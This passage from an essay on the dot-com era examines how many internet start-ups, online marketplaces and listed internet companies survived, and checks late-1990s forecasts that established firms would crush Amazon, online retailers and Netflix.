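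Like Teece's cases, these two can't show how often shared assets cause this kind of trouble. They do, however, expose a weakness in the usual advice to put a new business in a separate unit, because a company that fully separates the two businesses gives up the brand, customers and distribution that were its main advantages over a start-up.

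## Internet start-ups, 1995 to 2005

Many of the companies that led new businesses on the web, such as Amazon, eBay and Yahoo, were start-ups. They were among thousands that raised money in the late 1990s, when investors paid high prices for almost anything connected with the internet. Share prices on NASDAQ, the American stock exchange that most of these companies joined, peaked in March 2000 and had fallen by more than three-quarters by September 2002. In *Lessons of the Last Bubble*, published in strategy+business, Tim Laseter, David Kirsch and Brent Goldfarb report that most people they asked thought about 90% of internet start-ups had failed. The researchers' own counts were closer to half.

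### Everyone who asked one fund for money

The most careful count comes from the files of a single venture capital fund, which opened in the north-eastern United States in 1999 with $75 million to invest. In *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?*, Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006) took 1,142 of the funding requests it received and checked what had happened to each business by the end of 2004. The sample includes hopeless plans as well as good ones, so it avoids most survivorship bias.

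Of the 1,142 requests, 139 came from businesses that did not plan to earn money through the internet. Another 205 came from internet businesses that never launched, meaning they never had both a website and something to sell on it. Ten more had incomplete records. That left 788 internet firms that had entered a market, and 376 of them (48%) survived through 2004.

The 376 include 57 firms that other companies had bought. Goldfarb and colleagues counted these as survivors if the buyer still offered the service and the firm had not gone bankrupt before the sale. They tried to separate the good sales from the desperate ones but couldn't, because every announcement described the sale as a success. The survival rate depends on how one treats these firms and the ones that never launched:

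| Acquired firms count as | Businesses that never launched | Survivors | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors | Left out | 376 of 788 | 47.7% |
| Exits | Left out | 319 of 788 | 40.5% |
| Survivors | Count as failures | 376 of 993 | 37.9% |
| Exits | Count as failures | 319 of 993 | 32.1% |

The last row is the closest match to the disk-drive counts, which included companies that announced a drive but never made one and did not separate acquisitions from failures. Only 19% of the disk-drive entrants remained in 1990, but some had entered 14 years earlier.

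Because one fund's files could still be unrepresentative, Goldfarb and Kirsch compared the firms in the files that raised venture capital elsewhere with venture-backed technology companies in general. The two groups were similar in most ways, though the fund may have attracted slightly weaker internet start-ups than average.

### Dating exits from old websites

Small private firms rarely announce that they have closed, so the researchers used the Internet Archive, which has saved copies of websites since 1996. If a firm's site had disappeared, they looked for the last saved copy. If the address now led to a different business, they compared the old copies with the original business plan to find out when the change happened.

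Some sites stayed online for years after the company behind them had gone. For these "living dead" sites, Goldfarb and colleagues dated the company's exit to the last change to the page, which was probably too early in some cases. Another 63 firms had blocked access to both their current site and the saved copies. The researchers counted them as exits and gave them random exit dates between 2000 and 2004. Leaving out these 63 firms did not materially change the results about funding.

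*Research Sheds New Light on Dot-com Bust* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2006), published by the authors' university, and strategy+business both described the 48% as a five-year survival rate. The firms entered in different years, so the figure does not measure survival over five years. A firm that launched in 1997 had about eight years in which to fail, compared with about four for one that launched in 2001. The Kaplan–Meier method accounts for this difference and gives a five-year survival rate of 53%. That is close to the 50.6% for all American establishments that opened in the year to March 2013 and higher than the 44.3% for the information sector.

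| Year of entry | Firms | Still operating at the end of 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 or earlier | 54 | 65% |
| 1997 | 52 | 58% |
| 1998 | 113 | 58% |
| 1999 | 217 | 50% |
| 2000 | 231 | 35% |
| 2001 | 109 | 44% |

Firms that launched in 2000 did worst, even though they had less time to fail than the older ones. But the sample makes the older firms look more successful than they were, because start-ups that closed before the fund opened in 1999 could not have written to it and so are missing from the files. Only four of the 412 recorded exits happened before 2000. The 53% is therefore probably a little too high.

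### Compared with cars, tyres, television and penicillin

Goldfarb and colleagues argued that new internet firms should be compared with firms in other new industries. From 2000 to 2004, an average of 14% of the firms in their sample exited each year. They took the other rates from Kenneth Simons's research on shakeouts:

| Industry | Period | Average yearly exit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Internet start-ups | 2000–2004 | 14% |
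| Cars | 1900–1909 | 15% |
| Cars, shakeout | 1910–1911 | 21% |
| Tyres | 1905–1920 | 10% |
| Tyres, shakeout | 1921 | 30% |
| Tyres | 1922–1931 | 19% |
| Television sets | 1950–1952 | 15% |
| Penicillin | 1943–1954 | 5.6% |
| Penicillin | 1955–1978 | 6.1% |

Makers of personal computers left the industry at about 16% a year, so the internet firms' rate was ordinary for a new industry. It may have been low, since the five years included the worst of the stock market collapse. The internet firms' highest yearly rate was 19%, in 2004.

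The comparison has errors in both directions. Counting the 57 acquisitions as exits would raise the internet rate to about 16%. But the sample includes almost no firms that entered after 2001, while the older industries' figures include firms that entered during and after their shakeouts. Goldfarb and colleagues calculated that leaving out these late entrants would at least double the exit rate for television makers. It is safe to say that internet start-ups did not fail unusually often, but not that they were unusually durable.

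### Capital raised made little difference

About 41% of the 788 firms had raised private equity, which here means money from any investor in exchange for a share of a private company. The investors included venture capital funds, wealthy individuals and the founders themselves. Only 14% of the firms had raised venture capital.

| Private equity raised | Firms | Survived through 2004 |
|---|---|---|
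| None | 478 | 47% |
| Up to $1.1 million | 110 | 41% |
| $1.2 million to $9.2 million | 121 | 43% |
| $9.4 million to $25 million | 39 | 49% |
| More than $25 million | 40 | 67% |

The last group may stand out because of when its firms entered, since few firms that entered after 2000 raised that much and earlier entrants survived more often in general. Goldfarb and colleagues found no significant difference between any funded group and the unfunded firms after allowing for the period of entry, how the firm planned to earn money and whether it had venture capital. In a separate model that used the exact amount raised, doubling the amount changed a firm's hazard by about 1%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

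The evidence is much weaker for very large sums. Firms with more than $25 million had an estimated hazard about 32% lower than firms with none, but there were only 40 such firms, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 64% lower and 30% higher. Sums that large may have helped a few firms, but there is no sign of a benefit in the range that most start-ups raised.

This is surprising because investors try to pick the best firms, so funded firms should survive more often even if the money itself has no effect. One explanation is that investors also close firms that a founder would have kept going, such as a small website that supports its owner comfortably but earns too little to be worth a venture capital fund's time.

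If that were the main reason, the funded firms should have done well by other measures. Goldfarb and colleagues therefore estimated the returns on 138 firms that had each raised at least $3 million and had together raised $2.92 billion. Half had closed, 17 had been sold or floated, and 52 were still private. Investors in the closed, sold and floated firms had lost 44.5% a year. Even if every private firm later sold for as much as the average of the 17, the whole group would have returned 11.1% a year, which was poor for venture capital. The venture-backed survivors were not clearly more popular than the others either. About a fifth had a website among the 100,000 most visited, compared with 15% of the others, but the numbers were too small for a firm conclusion.

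All these results concern how much capital firms raised, not how much their businesses needed. Most of the 788 firms sold services, advertising or subscriptions and needed little plant or equipment, so a firm with $20 million could spend much of it on finding customers faster. The researchers found weak evidence that large sums helped firms that made their own products, perhaps because those firms needed expensive equipment, but the result disappeared when they measured funding differently.

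### Get Big Fast

Goldfarb and colleagues blame a strategy called "Get Big Fast" for the poor results of so much investment. Companies following it spent heavily to win customers before rivals did, and expected to earn profits once they dominated the market. One venture capitalist told Business Week in November 1999 that he wanted the leading company in each market, and that "number three is why bother".

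The strategy makes sense for services with strong network effects, meaning that they become more useful as more people use them. Sellers go to eBay because the buyers are there, and buyers go because of the sellers. A shopper at an online toy shop gains almost nothing from its other customers, but many investors applied the argument to online shops too.

Goldfarb and colleagues built a model of herding to explain how experienced investors could all make the same mistake. In the model, venture capitalists invest one after another. Each has some private evidence about whether a market suits a large, expensive company or a small one, and can see how earlier investors bet but not what evidence they had. Nobody learns for some time whether the bets have paid off.

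In the worked example, the first investor believes a large opportunity is about 1.4 times as likely as a small one. Private evidence that the opportunity is small halves those odds, so an investor who has it makes a small bet. After five large bets in a row, a sixth investor thinks a large opportunity is about 2.1 times as likely. The same private evidence is no longer strong enough to change the decision, and the investor makes a large bet too. From then on, large bets provide no new information, because every investor would make one whatever their private evidence.

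The herd breaks up when the first large bets fail. In the example, the venture capitalists switch to small companies within a few turns, but their funders see only that investments are failing, and withdraw just as the venture capitalists' judgement improves. This resembles what happened after 2000. New commitments to internet venture funds fell from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001.

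The most debatable part of the argument is that there were too few internet start-ups. If people believed that only the first big company in a market could win, many would not have bothered to start a second. The firms that did enter then faced less competition, which would explain why so many survived. Goldfarb and colleagues compared this with two other explanations:

- Excitement about the internet drew in too many weak firms. In that case, exit rates should have been unusually high, and they weren't.
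- Get Big Fast was the right way to survive but cost too much to be profitable. In that case, the firms with the most money should have been much more likely to survive. The results give this little support, although the 40 richest firms leave some room for it.

The evidence against both alternatives is stronger than the evidence for "too little entry". Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that the survival rates are their only evidence for it, and nobody can count companies that people decided not to start. By their own figures, the number of internet firms receiving venture capital rose from about 50 a quarter in early 1998 to 490 in the first quarter of 2000. Each market could still have had too few firms, but that is hard to see in the totals.

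Webvan, an online grocer, applied the strategy to a business that really did need a lot of capital. In the first half of 1999 it had revenue of $395,000 and lost $35.1 million, according to strategy+business. It nevertheless signed a $1 billion contract for 26 automated warehouses, each able to sell as much as 18 ordinary supermarkets. It built three, used 30% to 40% of their capacity, and filed for bankruptcy in 2001. FreshDirect, a later company with a similar service, supplied New York from one warehouse and became profitable by 2006. This comparison is weak evidence, because it covers only two companies and New York is an unusually good place to deliver groceries. Still, raising more money let Webvan build expensive warehouses before it knew whether it would have enough customers to fill them.

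### Patents among companies that went public

Only a small minority of internet start-ups ever sold shares to the public. In *Patents and the Survival of Internet-related IPOs*, Iain Cockburn and Stefan Wagner followed 356 that did so on NASDAQ between February 1998 and August 2001. The group included some ordinary software companies. By March 2005, 225 of the companies (63%) had left the exchange, but most of them had not failed:

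| Type of company | Companies | Still trading | Merged or acquired | Delisted for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet services | 210 | 30% | 41% | 28% |
| Internet software | 82 | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Other software | 64 | 53% | 28% | 19% |
| All | 356 | 37% | 38% | 25% |

"Failure" here means bankruptcy or a share price that stayed below the exchange's $1 minimum. A company could lose its listing for a low share price and still be in business.

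Fewer than half of the companies had applied for a patent. Cockburn and Wagner compared these companies with the rest, allowing for differences in age, sales, profits, cash, type of business and the state of the stock market. The table shows the hazard ratios, with brackets around results that could easily be due to chance.

| Characteristic | Leaving for any reason | Being acquired | Failing |
|---|---|---|---|
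| At least one patent application | 0.64 | 0.61 | (0.67) |
| Each additional application | 0.95 | 0.90 | (1.00) |
| $100 million more in assets at flotation | 1.08 | (0.93) | 1.27 |
| Backed by venture capital | (1.09) | 1.44 | (0.79) |
| NASDAQ index 1,000 points higher before flotation | 1.33 | (1.23) | 1.40 |

If a company without patents had a 20% chance of leaving the exchange in a given year, a similar company with at least one application would have had about a 13% chance. (The ratios for additional applications come from a second model that also included the quality of the patents.)

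Cockburn and Wagner concluded that companies without patents were much less likely to survive. The table supports this best for acquisitions, since companies with more patents were clearly less likely to be bought. Additional patent applications made no difference to the risk of failure. Having at least one application may have reduced that risk by a third, but this estimate is based on only 89 failures and is too uncertain to rely on.

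Whether a lower chance of acquisition is an advantage depends on why companies were bought. Patents could have helped a company stay independent when it wanted to, or made it too expensive for buyers. Staying independent could also have been worse for shareholders, who might have preferred a sale in 2001 to holding their shares. The evidence faintly suggests that a few good patents attracted buyers, since each patent that later inventors cited at least seven times was associated with a 17% higher hazard of acquisition. Useche found a similar contrast between the number and quality of patents among European software companies.

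Cockburn and Wagner acknowledged that the patents may also have been a sign of a better company rather than a cause of its survival. Part of the apparent benefit could also come from survival leading to patents, because the study classed a company as having patents if it had applied for one at any time up to March 2005. A company that stayed in business for six years therefore had much longer to apply than one that was bought after one year.

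*Patents and the Survival of Internet-related IPOs* found no general benefit from business-method patents, which American companies could get more easily after a 1998 court ruling. Companies that had applied for one were not significantly less likely to leave the exchange, and further applications made almost no difference. However, companies whose business-method patents attracted many citations were more likely to be acquired. Only 17 companies held patents that the Patent Office had placed mainly in its business-method class, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The published version kept the same conclusions as the earlier one.

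The companies that had raised the most money were more likely to fail. Each additional $100 million in assets when a company went public was associated with a 27% higher hazard of failure. (The text of the study gives a far smaller figure, which doesn't match its table of estimates.) Companies that went public when share prices were high also did worse. Cockburn and Wagner think this shows that stock-market investors were giving large sums to weak companies. The result is consistent with Goldfarb and colleagues' conclusion that the amount of capital raised was a poor predictor of survival, but it does not show that the money harmed the companies.

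### Business-to-business marketplaces

None of these studies separates start-ups from the internet businesses of established firms. A count of online marketplaces, where companies bought supplies from one another, comes closer to doing so. In *E-Marketplace Survival Strategies* (strategy+business, 2002), Tim Laseter and Christopher Capers rechecked 1,802 marketplaces from a list that consultants had compiled in early 2001. They tested whether each web address still worked, looked for recent news and e-mailed to see whether anyone replied.

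They managed to classify about 1,100 marketplaces. Of these, 45% had failed and 7% had merged or been bought, which left 48% operating on their own. Failure depended heavily on who owned the marketplace:

| Owner | Failed by 2002 |
|---|---|
| Consortium of established companies | 21% |
| Independent company listed on the stock market | 38% |
| Independent company with venture capital, still private | Slightly above 45% |

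A consortium was a marketplace that a group of incumbents, often competitors, set up for their own industry. Car manufacturers owned Covisint, for example, and were also its biggest customers, so it didn't have to persuade strangers to trade there. In Teece's terms, the incumbents already held the complementary asset that mattered most. Consortia had also started later on average and had more money, which could explain some of the difference.

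Rosenzweig, Laseter and Roth (2011) studied the survival of 854 online marketplaces in *Through the service operations strategy looking glass*. After accounting for each marketplace's industry and services, they found that consortium ownership still improved the odds of survival, except for the consortia that moved first. Marketplaces also did better when buyers in their industry needed a lot of information that was easy to write down, and when the site helped several buyers and sellers work together.

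In a later strategy+business article, Laseter, Kirsch and Goldfarb give a survival rate of 55% for "nearly 2,000" marketplaces at least two years after September 2002. This figure may restate the 45% failure rate from 2002. If so, it covers only the 1,100 marketplaces that Laseter and Capers could classify, and merged ones count as survivors. The rate for the whole list could then be lower, at about a third if all the other 700 had closed.

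The count is also of marketplaces rather than companies. VerticalNet alone ran 59 of them. Nearly all were still online, so the failure rate in Pennsylvania, VerticalNet's home state, was only a fifth of the national rate, even though the company's shares had become almost worthless.

George Day, Adam Fein and Gregg Ruppersberger projected that the number of marketplaces would fall by 88%, from 1,520 in 2001 to 180 in 2003, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Surviving the Shakeout*. The 2002 figures suggest that this was too pessimistic, unless most of the remaining sites closed within a year. They argued that incumbents have the advantage where the internet merely improves an existing trade, and that new firms have it where the internet creates a new one, as with eBay. This distinction fits the marketplaces well, but one of their examples of a new market open to new firms was television,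 which established radio makers came to dominate.

### Start-ups first funded at the peak

By September 2002, 22% of the 1,842 companies that first received venture capital in 1999 had gone out of business, as had 18% of those first funded in 2000, according to figures from the research firm VentureOne reported by Datamation. The average for companies first funded between 1992 and 1998 was 15%. Those older companies had had four to ten years in which to fail, and the 1999 group only about three, so the gap between companies of the same age was much wider than seven percentage points.

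These figures cover every industry. Of the healthcare companies funded in 1999 and 2000, 9% had closed, compared with 20% in information technology and more than 27% in products and services, a group that included many online shops.

VatorNews' *Grossly underreported* (2007) gives a later VentureOne failure rate of 38% for the 4,757 companies that received venture capital in 1999 and 2000. Only 2.7% had gone public. The 2002 figures also make the failure rate of about 7% for software start-ups look even more doubtful, because VentureOne had counted three times that share of the 1999 companies as failures more than two years before Mann and Sager's study ended.

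### Why the counts differ

The headline figures range from 22% of companies out of business to 63% off the stock exchange. Much of the gap comes from acquisitions, which Cockburn and Wagner counted as exits and Goldfarb and colleagues counted as survivals. Separating them makes the groups easier to compare:

| Group | Counted in | Failed or closed | Acquired or merged | Still independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
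| Firms that asked one fund for money (Goldfarb and colleagues) | 2004 | 52% | 7% | 40% |
| Companies listed on NASDAQ (*Patents and the Survival of Internet-related IPOs*) | 2005 | 25% | 38% | 37% |
| Business-to-business marketplaces (strategy+business) | 2002 | 45% | 7% | 48% |
| Companies first funded in 1999 (Datamation) | 2002 | 22% | Not given | Not given |
| Companies funded in 1999 and 2000 (VatorNews) | 2007 | 38% | Not given | Not given |

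The listed companies and the firms that wrote to the fund were about equally likely to remain independent, but the listed ones failed half as often because other companies bought so many of them. By the time a company went public, it had usually shown that it could attract customers, and its flotation had raised $143 million on average, so even a struggling one had something worth buying. Most of the firms that wrote to the fund had never raised money from investors, and few potential buyers would have heard of them when they ran into trouble.

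The VentureOne figures are lower partly because they include healthcare and other businesses that had little to do with the internet, and because the first count came only three years after the 1999 companies were funded. How researchers looked for failures probably affected the figures too. Of the 113 venture-backed firms whose websites Goldfarb and colleagues checked one by one, 48% had closed by 2004, ten percentage points more than VentureOne reported for its much larger group in 2007.

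## Forecasts that online firms would be crushed

About half the internet start-ups in the most careful count survived to the end of 2004. But in the late 1990s, journalists and analysts repeatedly predicted that established shops would overwhelm new online ones, or that the online ones would soon run out of money. Several explained their reasoning in full, so we can check their arguments as well as whether their predictions came true.

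### Barnes & Noble takes on Amazon

Jeff Bezos opened Amazon as an online bookshop in July 1995. The company stocked few books and ordered most titles from a distributor or publisher after a customer had chosen them. Customers waited five days on average. Martin (1996) wrote in the *Fortune* article *The Next Big Thing* that companies like Amazon could challenge much larger ones partly because they needed so little property.

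Nine months later the same magazine published the opposite argument, Stross's *Why Barnes & Noble May Crush Amazon* (1997). Barnes & Noble, the largest American bookshop chain, had sales of about $3 billion a year and had opened its own website that May. Stross thought Amazon's low need for capital was a weakness, because a large competitor could easily copy a business that consisted mainly of a website. The hard part was paying for books, storing them and moving them cheaply, and Barnes & Noble already knew how to do that. He expected this to give the chain three advantages:

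- It could deliver faster, because its New Jersey warehouse held 400,000 titles, while Amazon stocked only a limited number of bestsellers.
- It could charge less, because the biggest buyer got the best prices from publishers. It opened its site with 30% off all hardcovers, and Amazon had to match the discount.
- It could afford to lose money online, because the website also advertised its shops. Amazon had no shops and had lost $6.7 million in its latest quarter.

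This is close to Teece's argument that an inventor with an easily copied product will lose to a company with the right complementary assets. Bezos accepted much of it. He told Stross that the question was whether Amazon could build a world-class brand before Barnes & Noble learned to be an excellent online retailer. In a 1999 interview in Sheff's *Jeff Bezos* (2000), he said that the people who had written Amazon off "had a logical argument", since Barnes & Noble's revenue had been 50 times as large.

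The headline said only that Barnes & Noble "may" crush Amazon and gave no date, so nobody can score it strictly. But Amazon was soon winning. In the seven months after Barnes & Noble went online, Amazon's annual sales rate rose from $60 million to $260 million and its customers from 340,000 to 1.5 million, according to Bezos's figures in a 1998 profile reprinted as Success' *From the Archives* (2010). By August 1998 the stock market valued Amazon at $6.4 billion and Barnes & Noble at $2.7 billion, according to Harmon's *Book 'Em* (1998). Knowledge at Wharton's *It's a Page-Turner* reports that revenue at Barnes & Noble's website quadrupled between 1997 and 1998, but the site had started two years after Amazon and stayed far behind.

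Stross was right that Amazon would have to take on the warehouse costs it had boasted of avoiding if it wanted to deliver faster. Two months after his article, Amazon opened a 200,000-square-foot warehouse in Delaware (Amazon, 1997). It told shareholders that its warehouse space had grown from 50,000 to 285,000 square feet during 1997, and that it had more than 200,000 titles in stock at the end of the year. In 1999 the space grew from roughly 300,000 square feet to more than 5 million in under twelve months, according to Amazon's report for that year. Publishers Weekly (2000) put the cost of handling orders in 1999 at $188.4 million, almost four times the previous year's figure and about 11% of sales.

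Amazon therefore survived by giving up the business model that Stross had criticized. He had wrongly assumed that it could not afford the alternative, but investors gave Amazon the money to build what Barnes & Noble already had. As Amazon's business came to need more capital, it also became harder for the next start-up to copy.

### A bond issue just before the crash

Amazon came closer to running out of money than its later success suggests. Its operating loss before certain costs grew from $18 million in the last quarter of 1998 to $175 million in the last quarter of 1999 (Amazon, 2000), although its American book sales had become profitable.

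On 11 February 2000 Amazon arranged to borrow 690 million euros. The announcement by Amazon (2000) is in euros, which were then worth slightly less than dollars, though writers often give the sum as $690 million. The loan was a convertible bond paying 6⅞% interest, or about 47 million euros a year. Under the terms in Amazon's *Prospectus Supplement*, lenders could exchange their bonds for shares at 104.947 euros each, so they would profit if the share price rose well above that.

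NASDAQ peaked a month later, and the share price fell instead. Amazon had the money by then, but it later recalled that it still had to get letters of credit, in which a bank guarantees payment, to buy inventory for the 2001 holidays. For the last quarter of 2001, it reported an operating profit of $59 million, again before certain costs, on sales of more than $1 billion.

If Amazon had tried to borrow in the summer of 2000, it might have got much worse terms or no loan at all. Stross's forecast could then have looked much better, even though his argument would have been the same.

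### "Amazon.toast" and "Amazon.bomb"

People who write about Amazon's critics often quote the phrase "Amazon.toast". The 1998 profile in Success attributes it to an unnamed analyst, commenting after Barnes & Noble opened its website in 1997. Sheff attributes it to George Colony, the head of the research firm Forrester. Josh Bernoff, also at Forrester, had written a similar joke about Apple the year before. By 2018 Bezos remembered the phrase as a headline, according to Fox Business' *How Jeff Bezos helped Amazon overcome a major competitor*. None of these accounts identifies a text from 1997, and the original has not been found, so it is unclear whether Colony gave a date or any conditions.

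The phrase "Amazon.bomb" comes from the cover of the financial weekly *Barron's* for 31 May 1999. The article made one forecast about Amazon's shares and another about its business. Financial Advisor's *Looking Back at a Bearish Call on Amazon* (2019) reports that the shares then cost $118.75 and that *Barron's* thought they could be worth less than $10. They later fell below $6. Financial Advisor puts the drop at about 95%, but that ignores Amazon's two-for-one share split in September 1999. Adjusted for the split, the shares fell 90%, from about $59 to just under $6. The forecast becomes less than $5 on the same basis, and although the shares did not fall quite that far, it was still a very good warning to anyone thinking of buying.

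The forecast about the business was poor. According to TheWrap's *Bezos Unearths 1999 Barron's Report Saying Amazon Will 'Bomb'* (2021), the *Barron's* cover called Bezos "just another middleman" and said the winners online would be companies selling their own products. The article also quoted Kurt Barnard, a retail consultant, as saying, "Once Wal-Mart decides to go after Amazon, there's no contest." Like Stross, Barnard relied on the incumbent's greater resources.

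A company's shares can be badly overpriced even when its business is sound, so a forecast about the shares is little guide to how the business will do. *Barron's* also had many chances to be right about the shares. In *Amazon.BOMB?*, a reply from the investment site Motley Fool, Gardner (1999) complained that the magazine attacked Amazon every three or four months.

### Forrester and the online retailers

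In April 2000 Forrester made the broader forecast that weak finances, growing competition and investors pulling out would drive most online-only retailers out of business by 2001. It expected established shops and catalogue companies to do better because they already had customers, stock and good relationships with manufacturers. In the published results of an accompanying survey of 50 leading retailers, 86% named growth as their top priority. That may suggest they were underestimating the danger, but it is not evidence of how many would fail.

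The forecast had three parts, each with its own timing:

| Products | Forrester's forecast | Some of what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Books, software, flowers | Consolidation by autumn 2000 | Barnes & Noble's website bought the bookseller Fatbrain that autumn, but Amazon and 1-800-Flowers stayed independent |
| Pet supplies, toys, electronics | Collapse before the next holiday season | Toysmart and Pets.com closed in 2000, and eToys in March 2001 |
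| Clothes, furniture | Stable until 2002 | The clothes shop Boo.com collapsed in May 2000, and Living.com and Furniture.com closed later that year |

Forrester was roughly right about toys and pet supplies but wrong about clothes and furniture, where it expected strong brands to protect sellers. Furniture was expensive to deliver and take back, whatever its brand.

No complete count of online retailers exists to test the word "most", but a list in Demers and Lev (2000) allows a partial test. *A Rude Awakening* lists 28 online sellers among the internet companies on the stock market. Three had merged into other companies by the end of April 2000, leaving 25. By the end of 2001, at least five of these had gone bankrupt or closed (eToys, Egghead, Value America, Musicmaker and Audiohighway), larger companies had bought at least five more, and at least twelve were still independent. Even if the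 other three had all failed, that would be only eight of the 25, or 32%.

This group had better chances than most online firms. Its members had all gone public by August 1999, and some of them, such as the travel agents and the auction site eBay, needed no warehouses. The group leaves out thousands of small private shops. Forrester's forecast therefore looks too pessimistic for the listed companies, but it could have been right about the rest.

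Most of the established shops survived, though some stopped running their own websites. Toys "R" Us agreed in August 2000 to sell online under its own name through Amazon, which would store and deliver its toys. The bookshop chain Borders, whose planned website Stross had counted as another threat to Amazon, handed its site to Amazon in 2001. The site kept the Borders name and used Amazon's warehouses.

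### *Barron's* counts the cash

The most precise forecast came on 20 March 2000, ten days after NASDAQ peaked. Willoughby reported in *Burning Up*, an article for *Barron's*, that at least 51 of 207 internet companies (25%) would use up their cash within twelve months. Pegasus Research International, a firm that evaluated internet shares, had calculated this from the companies' published accounts.

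Pegasus calculated how long each company's cash would last, assuming that the company would keep earning and spending at the same rate and would raise no new money. For example, if a company had $30 million at the end of 1999, and had taken in $20 million and spent $35 million in the last three months of the year, it was "burning" $15 million a quarter and its cash would last six months.

Several companies protested the same day. Internet News' *Gloomy Internet Study Still Attracting Attention* reported that the online business marketplace VerticalNet complained that Pegasus had ignored recent investments. The objection was fair because the accounts were almost three months old. Microsoft had since agreed to put $100 million into VerticalNet, and Amazon had issued its bond. Willoughby mentioned both but left the ranking unchanged. The music shop CDNow, which Willoughby said had less than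 a month's cash, replied that it had enough for at least six months, according to The Register's *Dotcoms deny they are running out of cash*.

Other objections were to the assumption that firms would keep spending at a steady rate. The last quarter of the year includes the holidays, when a retailer's sales and advertising are unusual. The internet provider Juno later said its spending varied too much with the seasons for a quarterly figure to be useful, and the online pharmacy PlanetRx said a single large purchase had inflated its rate.

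Michael Wolff, author of *Burn Rate*, challenged the most important assumption, that financial markets would suddenly dry up. He told Internet News that this was "an extreme view" because there had never been more money looking for investments. Within three months he was clearly wrong. Willoughby (2000) reported in his June update, *Up In Smoke*, that internet shares had fallen by half since their peak and that companies had withdrawn or postponed 14 further share sales worth $1.3 billion.

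The update also showed that companies had changed their behaviour, contrary to the method's assumption. They burned $1.15 billion in the first quarter of 2000, 24% less than in the previous quarter. Yet 66 of the 227 companies with negative cash flow now had less than a year's cash, up from 59 three months earlier, even though the industry as a whole had enough for 13 years.

The table covers 16 companies. Willoughby named 15 of them in the March article, and Internet News added MarketWatch, which was sixth on the list.

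| Company | Months of cash left | In March 2001 | At the end of 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot Network Services | Almost none | Still trading | Failed |
| CDNow | Less than 1 | Sold to Bertelsmann | Sold |
| Peapod | Less than 1 | Rescued by the grocer Ahold | Sold to Ahold |
| drkoop.com | 3 | Rescued by new investors | Failed |
| MyPoints | 4 | Still trading | Sold to United Airlines |
| Egghead | 4.4 | Still trading | Failed |
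| FTD.com | 6 | Still trading | Merged into its parent |
| Amazon | 10 | Still trading | Independent |
| PurchasePro | 10.2 | Still trading | Failed |
| eToys | 11 | Bankrupt | Failed |
| VerticalNet | Not given | Still trading | Independent |
| Medscape | Not given | Sold to MedicalLogic | Sold |
| Secure Computing | Not given | Still trading | Independent |
| MarketWatch | Not given | Still trading | Independent |
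| Infonautics | Not given | Still trading | Merged with Tucows |
| Intraware | Not given | Still trading | Independent |

Only eToys went bankrupt within the year. Anyone who had read the article as a list of companies about to close would have been wrong about the other 15. But Willoughby had predicted sales as well as closures. He wrote that scores of internet companies would probably get into trouble before the end of 2000, and that many would have to sell to stronger rivals or go out of business. That was too early for most of these 16, since only three had done either by March 2001. By the end of 2002, five had failed and six had sold or merged, so 69% were no longer independent. (FTD.com's merger was a reorganization within its own group and not a sign of distress.)

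The number of months of cash a company had left was a poor guide to whether it would fail. CDNow and Peapod had almost no cash and found buyers, while eToys and PurchasePro had more than most and went bankrupt. A company with loyal customers was worth buying even when it had run out of money. But the delay greatly reduced what CDNow's shareholders received. Bertelsmann bought the company for about $117 million, when an earlier deal with the record club Columbia House would have been worth more than $300 million.

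These 16 were among the best known of the 51, so the others may have done worse. Checking whether the list was better than chance would also require tracing the 156 companies not on it. Of the internet companies that joined NASDAQ at about this time, 63% had left by March 2005, so a high rate of departures doesn't prove much by itself.

The article may also have helped cause what it predicted. On the day of publication, CDNow's shares fell almost 17%, drkoop.com's nearly 16% and Secure Computing's 14%. A low share price made it harder to raise money. Tim DeMello, founder of the online grocer Streamline, said investment firms had used the list to find desperate companies. Within days he had received at least nine offers, on terms he called ridiculous.

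Early in 2001, Pegasus estimated that more than a third of listed internet companies would run out of cash by the end of the year. CFO reported that the top 15 companies on its list should have run out in late 2000, but that many had taken "evasive action" by borrowing or finding an investor. *Barron's* also made a forecast that could hardly be wrong, that seven companies would soon have either good or bad news.

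### Did investors foresee who would fall?

If low cash was the main danger, the shares of cash-poor companies should have fallen most in the crash. Demers and Lev tested this on companies that served consumers. An index of internet shares fell by about 45% between February and May 2000, but losses varied widely between companies. From the end of 1999 to the end of May 2000, drkoop.com lost 89% of its market value, eToys 81% and Amazon 35%.

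Few of these companies made a profit, so investors often judged them by the price-to-sales ratio, which is market value divided by revenue. Demers and Lev used a model to predict each company's normal ratio from its number of website visitors, the time they spent on the site, and the company's spending, cash and number of announced partnerships. A company with a predicted ratio of 60 and an actual ratio of 80 was overpriced by 20 points compared with similar companies.

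Companies that looked overpriced in February fell further by May, although the relationship was fairly weak. Companies that had joined the stock market more recently also fell further. Neither size nor remaining cash made a measurable difference. The cash result seems to contradict *Barron's*, but investors had already been paying less for companies that were short of cash, so the February prices may have reflected much of the danger. The test also covered only 47 companies over three months, and it measured share prices rather than survival.

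The study also found that in 1999 investors paid more for companies that spent heavily on marketing and product development, as if these costs were investments that would pay off. On average, they no longer did so after the crash. A company that had followed the advice to get big fast was then left with high costs that investors had stopped rewarding.

### Netflix, Blockbuster and Walmart

Kurt Barnard's argument about Walmart's resources was soon tested in another market. Netflix, a start-up founded in 1997, rented out DVDs by post for a monthly fee. Walmart introduced a similar, cheaper service in 2003. Blockbuster, the largest video rental chain, followed in August 2004.

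That October, Netflix cut its own price and said it expected Amazon to enter the market too. Its shares fell by about 40% in a day, so investors evidently thought three large competitors would do it serious harm. A share price is only a rough forecast, though, because it combines the chance of failure with the size of future profits.

Amazon never opened a DVD rental service in the United States. Walmart closed its own in May 2005 and directed its customers to Netflix. Walmart had far more money than Netflix, but DVD rental was a tiny part of its business and it had little reason to keep spending on the service.

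Blockbuster was a much more dangerous opponent because it had shops. From late 2006 its online customers could return a DVD to a shop and take another home free, and in the second quarter of 2007 Netflix lost subscribers for the first time. But every free rental cost Blockbuster money, and it was heavily in debt. Its chief executive left in 2007 after a dispute with a large shareholder, and his successor raised prices and cut back the online service. Blockbuster filed for bankruptcy in 2010. The shops had helped it compete much as Teece's argument about complementary assets would predict, but the company could not afford to keep offering the free rentals.

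### Famous firms and groups of firms

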